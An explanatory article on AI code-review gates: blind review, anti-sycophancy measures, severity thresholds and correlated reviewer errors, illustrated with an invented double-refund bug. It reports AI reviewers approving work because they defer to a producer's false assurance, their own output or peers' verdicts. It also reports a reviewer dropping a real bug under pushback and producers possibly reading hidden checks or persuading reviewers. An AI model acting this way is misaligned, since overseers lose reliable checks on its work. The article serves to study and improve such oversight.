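# Blind review, anti-sycophancy measures and severity thresholds in AI review gates

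## What an AI review gate is and why a reviewer may defer

A quality gate is a check that work must pass before anyone merges or releases it. In software, the check has usually been a set of automated tests plus a colleague who reads the change. In an AI review gate, a language model does some or all of the reading. Often a language model also wrote the code, so one agent decides whether another's work is good enough to merge. This works only if the reviewing agent judges the code on its merits, and language models are prone to approve for other reasons. One common remedy is blind review, which withholds some information from the reviewing agent. Teams must also decide how serious a problem has to be before it stops the work.

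### From change to decision

The producer is the agent or person who makes the work. When a producer changes existing code, the lines removed and the lines added form a diff. A pull request presents the diff, with a title and a description, for review before the change is merged into the shared code. The changed software is usually released to users later. A gate can be placed at merging or at release.

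The reviewer, the agent that judges the work, can return findings, a verdict or both. A finding reports one problem, ideally with the line where it occurs, and a verdict is a decision about the whole change. *Pull request reviews*, a help page from the code-hosting site GitHub, lists three verdicts (comment, approve, request changes) and notes that administrators can require approval before merging. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, by Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, describes a similar process for human reviewers at Google. An engineer picks one or more reviewers, answers their comments, and merges the change once the reviewers reply that it looks good to them.

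Reviewers often give each finding a severity, a label such as critical, high, medium or low that indicates how much harm the defect would do. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for a service that posts AI findings on pull requests, lists three labels: Important for a bug to fix before merging, Nit for a minor issue, and Pre-existing for a bug that was there before the change. None of these blocks a merge by itself, so a team that wants blocking has to write its own rule, such as refusing to merge while there are any Important findings. To do so, the team has to choose a blocking threshold, which is the severity (or the probability that a finding is real) at which the gate stops a release. At any threshold, the reviewer can still raise a false alarm about correct work or miss a real defect.

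### A refund that pays twice

The following case is invented. A shop runs a refund service, a small program that tells a payment provider to return money to a customer. Now and then the provider does not answer in time and the refund fails. The shop asks a coding agent to fix this, and the agent makes the program try up to three times:

```diff
- return provider.refund(order, amount, key=new_key())
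+ for attempt in range(3):
+     try:
+         return provider.refund(order, amount, key=new_key())
+     except Timeout:
+         pass
+ raise RefundFailed(order)
```

The agent writes in the description: "Retries are safe. Every request carries a key, and the provider ignores duplicates." The second sentence is true, but the provider recognizes a duplicate by its key, and the new code makes a new key on every pass through the loop. A request can time out even though the provider received it, because the reply got lost. The next attempt then counts as a new refund, and the customer gets the money twice. A small change would fix this: making the key once, before the loop starts.

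The agent also wrote a test, which passes because it simulates a provider that never received the first request. So the pull request looks well supported. A reviewer can still find the bug from those seven lines alone by following the key through them instead of trusting the description.

### What blind review hides

Blind review comes from scholarly publishing. *The Blind Shall See! The Question of Anonymity in Journal Peer Review* (Pontille and Torny, 2014) traces how anonymity became a central issue for journals between 1950 and 1970. "Double blind" review, where neither author nor reviewer knows who the other is, became a settled category from the 1980s on. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (Fox et al., 2023) reports a large randomized trial at the journal *Functional Ecology*. Papers got lower ratings when reviewers could not see the authors' names,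 and authors from richer or more English-speaking countries did much better than others only when reviewers could see the names. The result may not generalize, because PLOS's *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* points out that 53% of the blinded reviewers in the trial's first two years guessed whose research they had, and that most of the ten known randomized trials found no effect.

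Those trials concern hiding names. A journal's reviewer never had the author's private notes. Much more can be hidden from a language model, because a program controls what goes into its prompt and what it can look up. The program can withhold four things, separately or together.

| Withheld | What the reviewer of the refund change still receives | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| The producer's conversation and reasoning | Diff, title, description, author's name, other reviews | The agent's notes on the provider's manual, and the steps by which it decided that duplicates do no harm |
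| The producer's identity | Diff, title, description, other reviews | The name of the agent and of the model it runs on |
| The description | Diff, author's name, other reviews, perhaps the shop's original request | The assurance that retries are safe |
| Other reviewers' verdicts | Diff, title, description, author's name | A first reviewer's approval and comments |

The usual way to withhold the conversation is to give the reviewer a fresh context, a new model session that contains nothing of the exchange in which the producer did the work. This ensures that the reviewer has not read the conversation, but the reviewer normally still receives the description with the diff, and in the refund case the false assurance is in the description. *Using Sub-agents as Quality Gates*, a practitioner's guide, therefore overstates the effect of such isolation when it holds that it structurally guarantees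 objectivity. Real tools pass such text to the reviewer. According to Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, the review tool PR-Agent puts titles, branch names and descriptions into its prompt, and CodeRabbit uses titles, descriptions and commit messages (the notes that producers attach to each saved step).

Reviewers can also work out who wrote a change when the name is hidden. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues hid authors' names from human reviewers at Google, the reviewers still identified the right person in 77% of ordinary reviews, mostly from the part of the code or the kind of change. With reviewers drawn at random from a large pool, the figure was about 5%. Hiding information can also deprive reviewers of something they need. A few reviewers in that study asked for the name because they had to know whether the author had permission to make the change.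 Similarly, a reviewer who sees only the diff of the refund code cannot tell whether the shop wanted three attempts, or any at all.

### Four routes to a wrong approval

If the reviewer approves the refund change, it may have done so for any of four reasons, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

Sycophancy is agreeing with what another party says because that party said it, despite evidence against it. Here the reviewer reads that retries are safe and repeats this in its approval without tracing the key. Most research on sycophancy concerns chatbots that give in to users' mistaken beliefs, but *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gives some reason to think the research also applies when the claim comes from a coding agent. Shapira and colleagues added a claim supporting a wrong answer to factual questions and varied who made the claim. The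 models followed experts, reference works and tools as well as users. They also followed users about as often when only an independent grader would see the answer, which suggests that promising a reviewer privacy from the producer would not help much. On this account, sycophancy is a general tendency to give assertions more weight than their support warrants.

A reviewer should change its mind when the producer offers new evidence, such as a test in which the provider's reply gets lost and only one refund goes out. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also allows for updating on new evidence, and its definition of sycophancy does not require the answer to be wrong. By that definition, a reviewer that approves a correct change merely because it trusted the description is also sycophantic. Withholding the producer's conversation and withholding the description are both meant to reduce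 sycophancy, since both contain the producer's claims. The other obvious approach is to make the reviewer more stubborn, but in experiments by Shapira and colleagues, prompts that reduced deference to users also made models less willing to accept well-supported corrections.

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the producer may go easy on the code because of self-preference, a model's tendency to judge its own output more favorably than equal output from elsewhere. In the refund case, such a reviewer would flag the fresh key in another model's code but pass it in its own. The sub-agent guide classes this leniency as sycophancy, but the two need different treatment because self-preference can operate where nobody has claimed anything. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two effects. A model may favor its own outputs over the alternatives, which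 earlier researchers attributed to its recognizing them or finding the text familiar. Or it may rate the same action as safer when the action appears in its own earlier turn of a conversation than when a user presents it in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues call the second effect self-attribution bias, and found that telling a model outright that it had written something did not by itself cause this bias.

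Withholding the producer's identity is meant to counter self-preference, but on this evidence deleting the model's name may accomplish little. A fresh context addresses deference that comes from the conversation. Neither measure removes a familiar style from the code. To address that, a gate would need a reviewer built on a different model.

Conformity is a reviewer's shift toward the verdicts of other reviewers without new evidence. In the refund case, the second reviewer notices that the key changes on every attempt, sees that the first has approved, and demotes its finding to a nit or drops it. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments from the 1950s, people misjudged the length of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that language models also follow a wrong majority, and do so more often when the majority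 is labeled as the model's own group. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, describe a code-review experiment with a result very similar to the refund case. One agent approved a change, and a second raised a real bug. The first replied without citing any code, and the second gave in, so the final review omitted the bug.

Review gates withhold other reviewers' verdicts to reduce conformity. In practice, the reviewers work in parallel, and a program or another agent collects the results. A gate that lets reviewers read one another's verdicts should at least not rely on how many of them agree. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that wrong agreement among peers is better at misleading a model that was right than correct agreement is at correcting one that was wrong, and recommends treating peers' answers as claims to check.

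The framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same work differently. Even an accurate description can cause it. If the agent titles its pull request "Minor reliability cleanup", the reviewer may look for untidy code, whereas "Change how we send refunds" would have led it to trace the payments. Shahriar and colleagues kept code fixed but varied the wording of the task, the author's reputation and an earlier verdict, and the security verdicts changed for all eight models they tried. Seeing an earlier verdict has an effect much like conformity. Hiding the producer's identity is the measure against reputation, which also sways models outside software. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, found that an older model, GPT-4o-mini, recommended rejecting scientific papers less often when it could see who had supposedly written them.

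Withholding the title and description removes the producer's framing, but the gate's instructions also frame the review. Telling a reviewer to verify that code meets security standards may lead it to do a routine compliance check, while telling it to identify threats encourages it to think like an attacker. Blind review can't remove this framing, because the reviewer needs some instruction.

The refund change is approved in all four cases, so the approval alone doesn't show which one occurred. To tell them apart, someone has to rerun the review with one thing altered, such as the sentence about retries, the session, the first reviewer's approval or the title, and repeat it often enough to rule out chance. If the reviewer then reports the bug, the altered item was at least part of the cause. If the reviewer never reports it under any alteration, the more likely explanation is that it cannot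 find this bug, in which case hiding information from it won't help.

Blinding is not always enough. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) describes a system in which a checker answers questions about a piece of code without seeing the reasoning of the model that first judged it. The system still did badly at telling correct solutions from subtly broken ones, in large part because it usually asked the same questions about both. For example, the answer to "Does every request carry a key?" is yes for both the broken refund code and the repaired version, while "Do all the attempts carry the same key?" gets different answers.

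### What the evidence has to answer

A gate's designer must decide what to hide from the reviewer, what other measures to add, and which findings should block a merge. Hiding the description from the refund reviewer removes a false assurance but also the statement of purpose, and reasoning alone cannot settle which matters more. A gate might also require a line of code as proof for every claim, use a different model as reviewer, or appoint a devil's advocate, a reviewer who argues against the others' verdict. Any of these might improve the reviewer's judgment or only make it more likely to object. If the reviewer finds the double refund but labels it medium, a gate that blocks only on critical findings will merge the change and the shop will pay twice. A gate that blocks on every finding will stop the double refund, but will also hold up correct changes whenever the reviewer raises a false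 alarm.

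## Published gate designs and their blocking rules

Several teams have published the instructions for their AI review gates. Some of the most detailed are for Autonomi's *Loki Mode*, a program that runs a group of language-model agents until they have built software from a written specification. Its source code is public, and its review rules are in *Quality Gates*. Version 7.5 of these rules, from spring 2026, lists eleven gates, including a blind review, a check against sycophancy and a rule for blocking by severity.

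### Who reviews a change in Loki Mode

The first reviewer checks only whether the code does what the specification requires. If it doesn't, the code goes back to the producer before anyone else reads it. Autonomi reasons that without this check, quality reviewers may approve clean, well-tested code that solves the wrong problem.

Three more reviewers then judge quality. Loki Mode picks them from six specialists and always includes the architecture specialist. It chooses the other two by counting trigger words in the diff and in the names of the changed files. For example, "password" and "sql" count toward the security specialist, and "cache" and "loop" count toward the performance specialist. If no word matches, it picks the security and test coverage specialists.

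Each of the three reviewers receives the names of the changed files, the diff, and an instruction to look only at its own subject. It does not get the producer's conversation, the description or the other reviewers' findings. It answers with pass or fail and a list of findings, each with a severity and a line number. The agent in charge must start all three at once and may not combine any results until all have finished, so an early approval can't influence a slower reviewer. After a fix, all three review the change again, including any that passed it the first time.

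This would hide the false assurance in the refund change, but the chosen specialists may be poorly suited to finding the bug. The seven changed lines contain none of the trigger words, so the change would go to architecture, security and test coverage. The architecture specialist looks for faults such as excessive coupling between parts of a program, and the security specialist looks for injected database commands, exposed passwords and similar faults. Neither has much reason to follow the refund key through the loop. The test-coverage specialist has a better chance because it reviews error paths and might notice that no test covers a lost reply. Loki Mode's *Quality Control Reference*, another of the project's rule files, describes a different trio that includes a reviewer for business logic, including requirements and edge cases, which would suit this bug better.

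The three reviewers also share a model. The version 7.5 rules specify Sonnet and the reference file specifies Opus, both Anthropic Claude models. By version 9.22, Loki Mode used Opus by default both to write features and to review them, so the design has no protection against self-preference.

Loki Mode adjusts its review to the number of agents at work. With fewer than ten, three reviewers read every change. Between ten and fifty, only high-risk changes get all three. Above fifty, Loki Mode reserves them for critical changes and leaves trivial ones to automated checks, on the grounds that review would otherwise hold up the whole system. Much then depends on who decides that a change is trivial, since a title like "Minor reliability cleanup" could make the refund change look harmless.

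### What happens when the reviewers agree

If all three reviewers pass a change, Loki Mode treats their agreement as suspicious and adds a devil's advocate, citing CONSENSAGENT, a 2025 research paper, in support. The prompt in its reference file tells this fourth reviewer that the others found no issues and that its job is to be contrarian. If it finds nothing wrong, it must explain why each category of problem is covered. That last instruction is sensible because it gives the devil's advocate an honest way to approve correct code.

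The first three reviewers have less freedom to report no issues, because their prompt in the same file includes the phrase "finding zero issues is suspicious". That may be true for a large change, but zero issues is the right answer for a correct seven-line change, and a reviewer that follows the prompt will have to invent one.

If the reviewers disagree, they debate for up to two rounds, during which they see each other's findings. This can reintroduce conformity, and nothing in the debate step would obviously prevent a reviewer from giving up a real bug, as one did in Qiu and Gill's experiment. The gate could at least receive the findings from before the debate, so that a reviewer would need evidence to withdraw one.

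### Whether a medium finding blocks

Version 7.5 of *Quality Gates* contradicts itself on whether medium findings block a merge. In its opening list and severity table, critical, high and medium findings all block, while low ones become a comment in the code for someone to deal with later. In the rules that follow the reviewers' prompts, only critical and high findings block, and medium ones go on a list while the merge goes ahead. The *Quality Control Reference* uses the stricter rule, under which medium findings block.

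In a handbook for people, this conflict between the severity table and the later rules would be a small editing mistake, and somebody would ask about it. But an agent reads this file as its instructions, and the product's slogan is that the agent does not ask questions. Which passage it follows may decide whether a change is merged. For example, if the test-coverage specialist reports the missing test for a lost reply and labels it medium, the severity table blocks the refund change, but the later rules let it through and the shop pays twice.

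Under the lenient rule in version 9.22's main instruction file, work may proceed to the next phase if there are no critical or high issues, and medium and low issues are advisory. The rule covers moves between project phases, such as from development to testing, so it doesn't quite settle what happens at a single merge.

### Appealing against a block

Autonomi also designed a way to overturn a block. Someone, presumably the agent whose work the gate has stopped, files counter-evidence against a finding, and a council of three judges considers it. The file has to identify the finding, state a claim, list supporting material and name one of six types of proof:

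- a file exists
- a test passes
- a text search finds nothing
- the reviewer misread the code
- the code is a duplicate of another path
- the finding is out of scope

The program silently drops an entry with any other type.

Allowing appeals makes sense because reviewers raise false alarms, and a reviewer who has seen only the diff will sometimes lack a fact that invalidates the finding. In Loki Mode's own example, a reviewer reports a critical bug in a folder that the project leaves out of its published package.

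The six types differ greatly in reliability, though. A program can check whether a file exists, but a claim that the reviewer misread the code is only the producer's opinion, which the blind review was meant to exclude. Even a passing test may prove little. The refund agent could truthfully submit its passing test, but that test doesn't cover a provider that received the first request.

The outcome of an appeal therefore depends on the judges, and version 7.5 again has two accounts of them. One passage describes a stand-in judge, a simple routine that approves any entry bearing one of the six labels. Another says that real language models are the default from version 7.5.4, and that the stand-in takes over if a model is missing or its provider has a temporary failure. On the second account, an outage would make appeals easier to win, which is surely backwards. The practical danger was limited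 at first because the council is off by default and, in versions 7.5.0 and 7.5.1, the ordinary start command did not reach it.

Later versions rely less on the reviewers' verdict. Autonomi now lists eight gates, and each run produces a receipt that separates facts, such as the diff and the result of the test command, from assessments by AI. The reviewers' verdict counts as an assessment and is not enough on its own for a change to get the headline "verified". If a review round returns no usable verdict, the program blocks completion by default.

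Loki Mode now also leaves about a quarter of the project's checklist items out of the producer's prompt and blocks completion if one of them fails. This makes it harder for the producer to build only what it knows the gate will check. Autonomi concedes that these items are stored in a file on disk, where an agent with access can read them.

### Bernstein: one reviewer, three possible answers

Bernstein, another program that coordinates coding agents, uses a single reviewer and controls its inputs more tightly. Under the rules in Bernstein's *Fresh-context review gate*, the reviewer always starts in a new session and receives the specification, the diff and the test output. Before sending the prompt, the program searches it for text from the producer's conversation and stops with an error if it finds any. The designers argue that a model is poor at catching its own blind spots, and that a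 producer that has worked for a long time in one session has drifted too far to review its own diff well. They also wanted the separation to be a setting that the program enforces, because they expected people relying on habit to eventually reuse a session by accident.

The search catches only verbatim text, so a paraphrase would get through. A comment in the code would too. If the refund agent had written "retries are safe" above its loop, the reviewer would read it as part of the diff. The test output is another leak, because the producer often writes the tests. In the refund case the tests pass, and that accurate result supports the wrong conclusion.

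Bernstein has three settings for the reviewer's model: it may be the producer's model, should be a different one if available, or must be a different one. Under the second setting, the program uses the producer's model and logs a warning if no other is available, so only the third guarantees a different model. The program compares model names without the provider's prefix, so two versions of one company's model would presumably count as different, although they may well share habits and blind spots. Bernstein's *Quality pipeline* also describes a check, off by default, by a model from another provider.

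The reviewer answers pass, fail or questions, and only a pass allows an automatic merge. The third answer is useful because a reviewer that has only a diff and a specification will often lack some fact, and with two answers it would have to guess. When reviewing the refund change, it could ask whether the provider treats a new key as a new refund. The merge would wait until someone looked that up, and they would then find the bug.

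This gate has no severity scale. The reviewer lists issues and gives a confidence between 0 and 1, but the merge rule uses neither, so the blocking threshold depends on the reviewing model. One reviewer might fail a change for a badly named variable, while another might pass it and note the same problem in the summary. Loki Mode does state its threshold explicitly, though it does so twice.

The two projects handle broken reviews the same way. Bernstein counts an answer that the program cannot parse as a fail, so an outage never leads to an approval. Qodex, a commercial review product, does the opposite: when the model or GitHub fails, its check comes back neutral and the merge can go ahead. Letting the change through carries little risk if a person still has to approve it, but in a fully automatic pipeline nobody else will review it.

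### Measuring suspicious agreement

Loki Mode calls its devil's advocate after any unanimous approval. agentic-qe's *Loki-Mode Quality Gates*, which documents a set of software-testing agents and evidently borrows from Loki Mode, tries to measure how suspicious an agreement is. After the reviewers have voted, the program combines four signals:

| Signal | Weight | How the program measures it |
|---|---|---|
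| Unanimous verdict | 30% | Whether all the votes are the same |
| Similar reasoning | 30% | Overlap between the words of the justifications |
| Uniform confidence | 20% | Standard deviation of the confidence scores |
| Consistent issue counts | 20% | Variation in how many issues each reviewer reports |

It measures word overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The result classifies the vote as independent, mild, moderate or severe, and a severe result can trigger a devil's advocate.

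However, reviewers also agree when they are right. Suppose each signal runs from 0 to 1, and three reviewers, working separately, all find the double refund. Each rejects the change, reports one issue and gives a confidence of 0.9. The signals for verdict, confidence and issue count are all at their maximum, so the score is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7 before the program compares the reviewers' wording. The wording will push it higher, since it is hard to describe this bug without "key", "retry" and "refund". Three reviewers who read the description, believe it, and approve the change with equal confidence and no issues would also start at 0.7.

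The score measures agreement but doesn't show whether it came from deference, a shared blind spot, or an obvious bug. It may still be useful as a low-effort way to choose which votes to review again, particularly if the gate applies it only to approvals, as Loki Mode does. An extra review of a unanimous rejection mostly creates another chance for a correct finding to be dismissed.

agentic-qe also uses the phrase "blind review" for something else. It runs a test-writing model several times in parallel, with different settings for randomness, and merges the resulting tests after removing near-duplicates. Nobody judges anyone's work there.

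### What the severity labels mean

Loki Mode's severity table has five levels. Critical means fix immediately, high means fix before committing, and medium means fix before merging. Low findings become comments for later, and cosmetic fixes are optional. The table gives no criteria for choosing a level, and the reviewers' prompts list four of the names without defining them. A few of the narrower gates give more guidance. For old code, Loki Mode counts removing a known business rule without approval as critical, and replacing a component without preserving its original interface as high.

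Anthropic lets teams that use its Code Review service define the label Important in a file. Its sample policy reserves the label for findings that would "break behavior, leak data or breach a policy", treats style and naming as nits, and allows at most five nits per review. The double refund plainly breaks behavior, so a reviewer following this policy could hardly call it less than Important.

By default, however, no finding blocks a merge. On GitHub, an automated check ends with a conclusion such as success or failure. Anthropic's check always ends with "neutral", which GitHub's *Status checks* lists as equivalent to success for later steps that depend on it. The service also publishes a machine-readable count of findings under each label, for example two Important findings, one nit and no pre-existing bugs. A team that wants a gate can write a short script that fails if the Important count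 is above zero. Anthropic still recommends requiring approval from a person responsible for the code being changed. Requiring a certain number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count one from a bot.

The sample review also includes a finding that Loki Mode's three quality reviewers would probably miss. A web page requests data from an older system every time it redraws. The project's plan requires the page to store the data instead, because the older system can handle only 50 requests a second. That limit doesn't appear in the diff, but the reviewer caught the problem because it had also read the plan.

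Other companies set the threshold by the kind of problem. Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI* fails agent-written code for any new reliability or security issue of low severity or above, but for maintainability issues only at medium or above. This is stricter than Loki Mode on bugs and matches the stricter of Loki Mode's two rules on maintainability. However, Sonar's findings come largely from fixed rules, which are unlikely to catch the refund bug whatever the threshold.

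Qodex also requires a finding to be verified before it can block a merge. The tool is advisory by default, but a team can choose the severity at which verified findings block. Bugs that the diff merely suggests never block, because the company believes that blocking on them "would destroy trust faster than missing a bug". Qodex gives no data for this claim about how developers behave. The rule also lets through critical bugs that are hard to reproduce.

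### Older rules for releases

Human-run projects have been writing such rules for decades, and some define their labels more carefully. Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a free operating system, treats three severities as release-critical. A bug is critical if it breaks unrelated software or the whole system, causes serious data loss, or opens a security hole on any machine with the package installed. Grave bugs have a generally narrower reach. They make the package itself mostly unusable, cause data loss, or expose the accounts of people who use the package. A bug is serious if it severely violates Debian's written policy, or if the package's maintainer or the release manager considers the package unfit for release.

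Microsoft's security bug bar is a table for rating security flaws by what an attacker gains and the obstacles to the attack. In the published sample, a flaw that lets an attacker take over someone's computer during ordinary use is "critical" if the user gets no warning, but only "important" if a warning appears first. Ratings in the sample also depend on how long the damage lasts, so a crash that forces the user to restart the machine ranks above one that only closes a program.

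The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The assessor rates how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access and user action it needs, and how much it harms the secrecy, correctness and availability of data. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. CVSS sets no blocking threshold, so its users choose their own. *Security gates*, a manual from the security-testing company Fluid Attacks, recommends that teams that aren't used to fixing flaws quickly start by blocking only scores of 9.0 or above and lower the threshold later, so that they don't tire of the gate at the start.

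| Rule | What the label turns on | The double refund |
|---|---|---|
| Loki Mode | The reviewing model's judgment | Blocks at high, unclear at medium |
| Anthropic's sample policy | Harm to behavior, data or policy | Important, but blocks only if the team adds a script |
| Debian | Reach, type of harm, policy | Blocks if the maintainer or release manager objects |
| Microsoft's bug bar | What an attacker gains, obstacles, how long damage lasts | Counts only if an attacker can exploit it |
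| CVSS | Ease of attack and damage | Counts only if an attacker can exploit it |

The older rules fit the refund bug poorly. It leaves the program usable, destroys no data and breaks nothing else, so its severity under Debian's definitions would depend on somebody's opinion. The two security scales wouldn't cover it until a customer learned to cause timeouts on purpose and collect the refund twice. A team that copies one of these scales into a reviewer's prompt can't expect it to cover ordinary mistakes with money.

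The older rules include criteria that the AI gates mostly leave out. Apart from Microsoft's distinction between lasting and passing damage, hardly any of these scales account for whether a mistake can be undone, which seems to be one of the more important criteria for a gate. A team can correct a wrong label on a web page the next morning, but it may never recover money it has paid out twice. A rule that blocks on any finding about payments, deletion or messages to customers, whatever its severity, would have stopped the refund change even with a medium label.

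### From a document to a working gate

A published design is good evidence that somebody thought of a rule and had a reason for it, but weaker evidence that the rule is running. For example, the main file of Loki Mode 9.22 lists the three parallel reviewers as planned in one table and as a feature since version 5.35 in another. The designs are also not independent evidence for the same idea, because agentic-qe took at least part of its design from Loki Mode.

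The figures in these documents don't show whether the gates catch more defects. Autonomi reports that its system solved 162 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of small programming tasks, with up to three retries, but this measures how well the system writes code. The company also acknowledges that it has no independent benchmark placement. Bernstein has tests confirming that the producer's conversation stays out of the prompt and that a fail blocks the merge. These tests show that the program follows its rules, but a reviewer that receives the right inputs can still miss a defect.

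Salesforce's *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI-Generated Code* describes a procedure that comes closer. Each new automated check starts in advisory mode, where developers see its findings but can merge anyway. The team also runs the check on a large collection of merged pull requests and lets it block only after it has detected problems there with high accuracy. A smaller team could run a similar test in an afternoon by adding a few changes that have known bugs, including the double refund, to a larger set of sound ones and counting how many of each the gate stops.

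## The theory of independent reviewers and blocking thresholds

Loki Mode hides the producer's description from its quality reviewers, and Bernstein hides the producer's conversation. According to an old result in decision theory, someone who reasons perfectly never expects to do worse by looking at more evidence, provided that looking takes no time or resources. A perfect reviewer would therefore want to read everything, which seems to make both choices a mistake.

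### Why an ideal reviewer would read everything

The statistician I. J. Good proved this result in a 1967 note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the proof. Good's decision-maker is a Bayesian, someone who holds a probability for each possibility, revises it by the rules of probability on learning something, and takes the action with the best expected outcome. Extra evidence lets a Bayesian choose a different action for each thing they might learn, instead of one action whatever the truth is. They can also ignore the evidence and act as they would have without it, so it can't lower the expected outcome. It raises the expected outcome if anything they might learn would change their choice. Frank Ramsey had proved much the same thing in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

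A review gate may hide evidence about what the work was for. Suppose a reviewer who sees only the refund diff thinks there is a 20% chance that the shop didn't want three attempts. Releasing an unwanted change leads to five hours of rework, and blocking a wanted one wastes two hours. The expected loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1 hour from releasing and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 hours from blocking, so the reviewer releases the change. A reviewer who had read the shop's request would know whether the shop wanted three attempts and would lose no time, so hiding the request wastes an average of one hour per change in this example.

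However, Good's guarantee uses the decision-maker's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the reviewer looks at the loop and puts the chance of a double payment at 10%, then reads the coding agent's statement that retries are safe. Coding agents write this in, say, nine out of ten sound changes and eight out of ten faulty ones, because the agent believes it either way. The statement should therefore lower the probability of a bug only from 10% to 9%. A reviewer who assumes that just one in ten faulty changes would carry such an assurance lowers it to 1.2%. Depending on how expensive a double payment is, that reviewer may pass a change that should be blocked.

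The second reviewer would still expect to benefit from reading the description, because Good's proof holds even when the reviewer's probabilities are wrong. The gate's designer therefore can't decide whether to withhold the description by asking the reviewer if it wants it. The designer has to compare what an ideal reader would gain from the description with what the actual reviewer loses by misreading it. Blinding helps only if the loss is larger.

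The designer can make this choice separately for each piece of text. The shop wrote its request before the code existed, so the reviewer can learn the code's purpose from it without reading a claim that the result is good. The agent's assurance is such a claim, and it contains little about the purpose. Bernstein's gate, which still passes on the specification, seems to separate the two kinds of text roughly correctly.

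Good's theorem has other exceptions, though they seem less important here. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the traditional view that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning, and a long description does take time to process. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, and a language model probably doesn't have precise ones. The theorem also assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't affect what the decision is about, but a producer that knows the reviewer will read its description may put its effort into persuasion instead of the code.

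### What a second and third reviewer add

Hiding reviewers' verdicts from one another is easier to defend, because the purpose of a second reviewer is to catch what the first one missed. If three reviewers each miss 40% of defects, and their misses are independent, all three miss a given defect only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time.

Now suppose that a quarter of all defects are invisible to all three reviewers, and that each reviewer independently misses 20% of the rest. Each reviewer alone still misses 25% + (0.2 × 75%) = 40%, so a team that tested its reviewers one at a time couldn't tell this case from the first. But together the three miss 25% + (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 75%) = 25.6%, four times the 6.4% they would miss if all their errors were independent. Two reviewers would miss 28%, so the third reduces misses by only 2.4 percentage points, and adding more reviewers with the same blind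 spot could never reduce them below 25%.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, develops a general theory of gates in which every reviewer must approve. Some errors fool reviewers more often than others, and these make up most of the errors that get past the first few reviewers. Later reviewers therefore face harder errors, and each adds less. In one of Han's examples, half of the submitted answers are wrong, each check catches 70% of errors, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the answers that pass are wrong, compared with the 0.24% calculated by assuming independence. After ten checks, assuming independence understates the failures about 3,000-fold. These results come from a model with invented inputs, but Han also shows how a team could estimate the correlation by running the reviewer at least twice on each of the producer's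 own known errors and counting how often both runs miss.

Blinding helps with only part of this problem. If the second and third reviewers see the first one's approval and copy it, the three together miss 40% of defects, the same as one reviewer alone. Hiding the approval lowers the figure to 25.6%, and blinding can't lower it further. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot can't bring it below 25%. Getting below 25% requires a reviewer that can catch some of the defects the others all miss. If the team replaces one of the three with a reviewer that also misses 40% of defects, but whose misses are unrelated to the others' blind spot, the three miss (0.4 × 25%) + (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 75%) = 11.2%.

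Such a reviewer may be hard to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a larger leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for shared companies and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A gate like Bernstein's that compares model names would count these two as different.

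These percentages can't be used directly in the arithmetic above. They describe which wrong answer two models choose when both fail, not how often both fail, and choosing a wrong option in a quiz is different from overlooking a bug. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is more relevant to a review gate. It had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences were logically related, and measured how far their errors coincided. By the usual formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. With r at 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 votes, and adding similar judges could never raise that above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it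 disagreed with most of 100 human annotators. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

In the example with the shared blind spot, the correlation between misses is 0.5, so the same formula makes the three reviewers worth 1.5 votes. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation could never raise that above two. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a related limit for majority votes. As the panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which something the voters share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

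Running the same model several times gives the weakest second opinion. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including judging whether short programs were correct. Repeated runs of one model voted almost identically, and a majority vote of three runs was barely better than a single run. Loki Mode's three reviewers share a model but have different instructions, so they probably differ more than that, but nobody has shown by how much.

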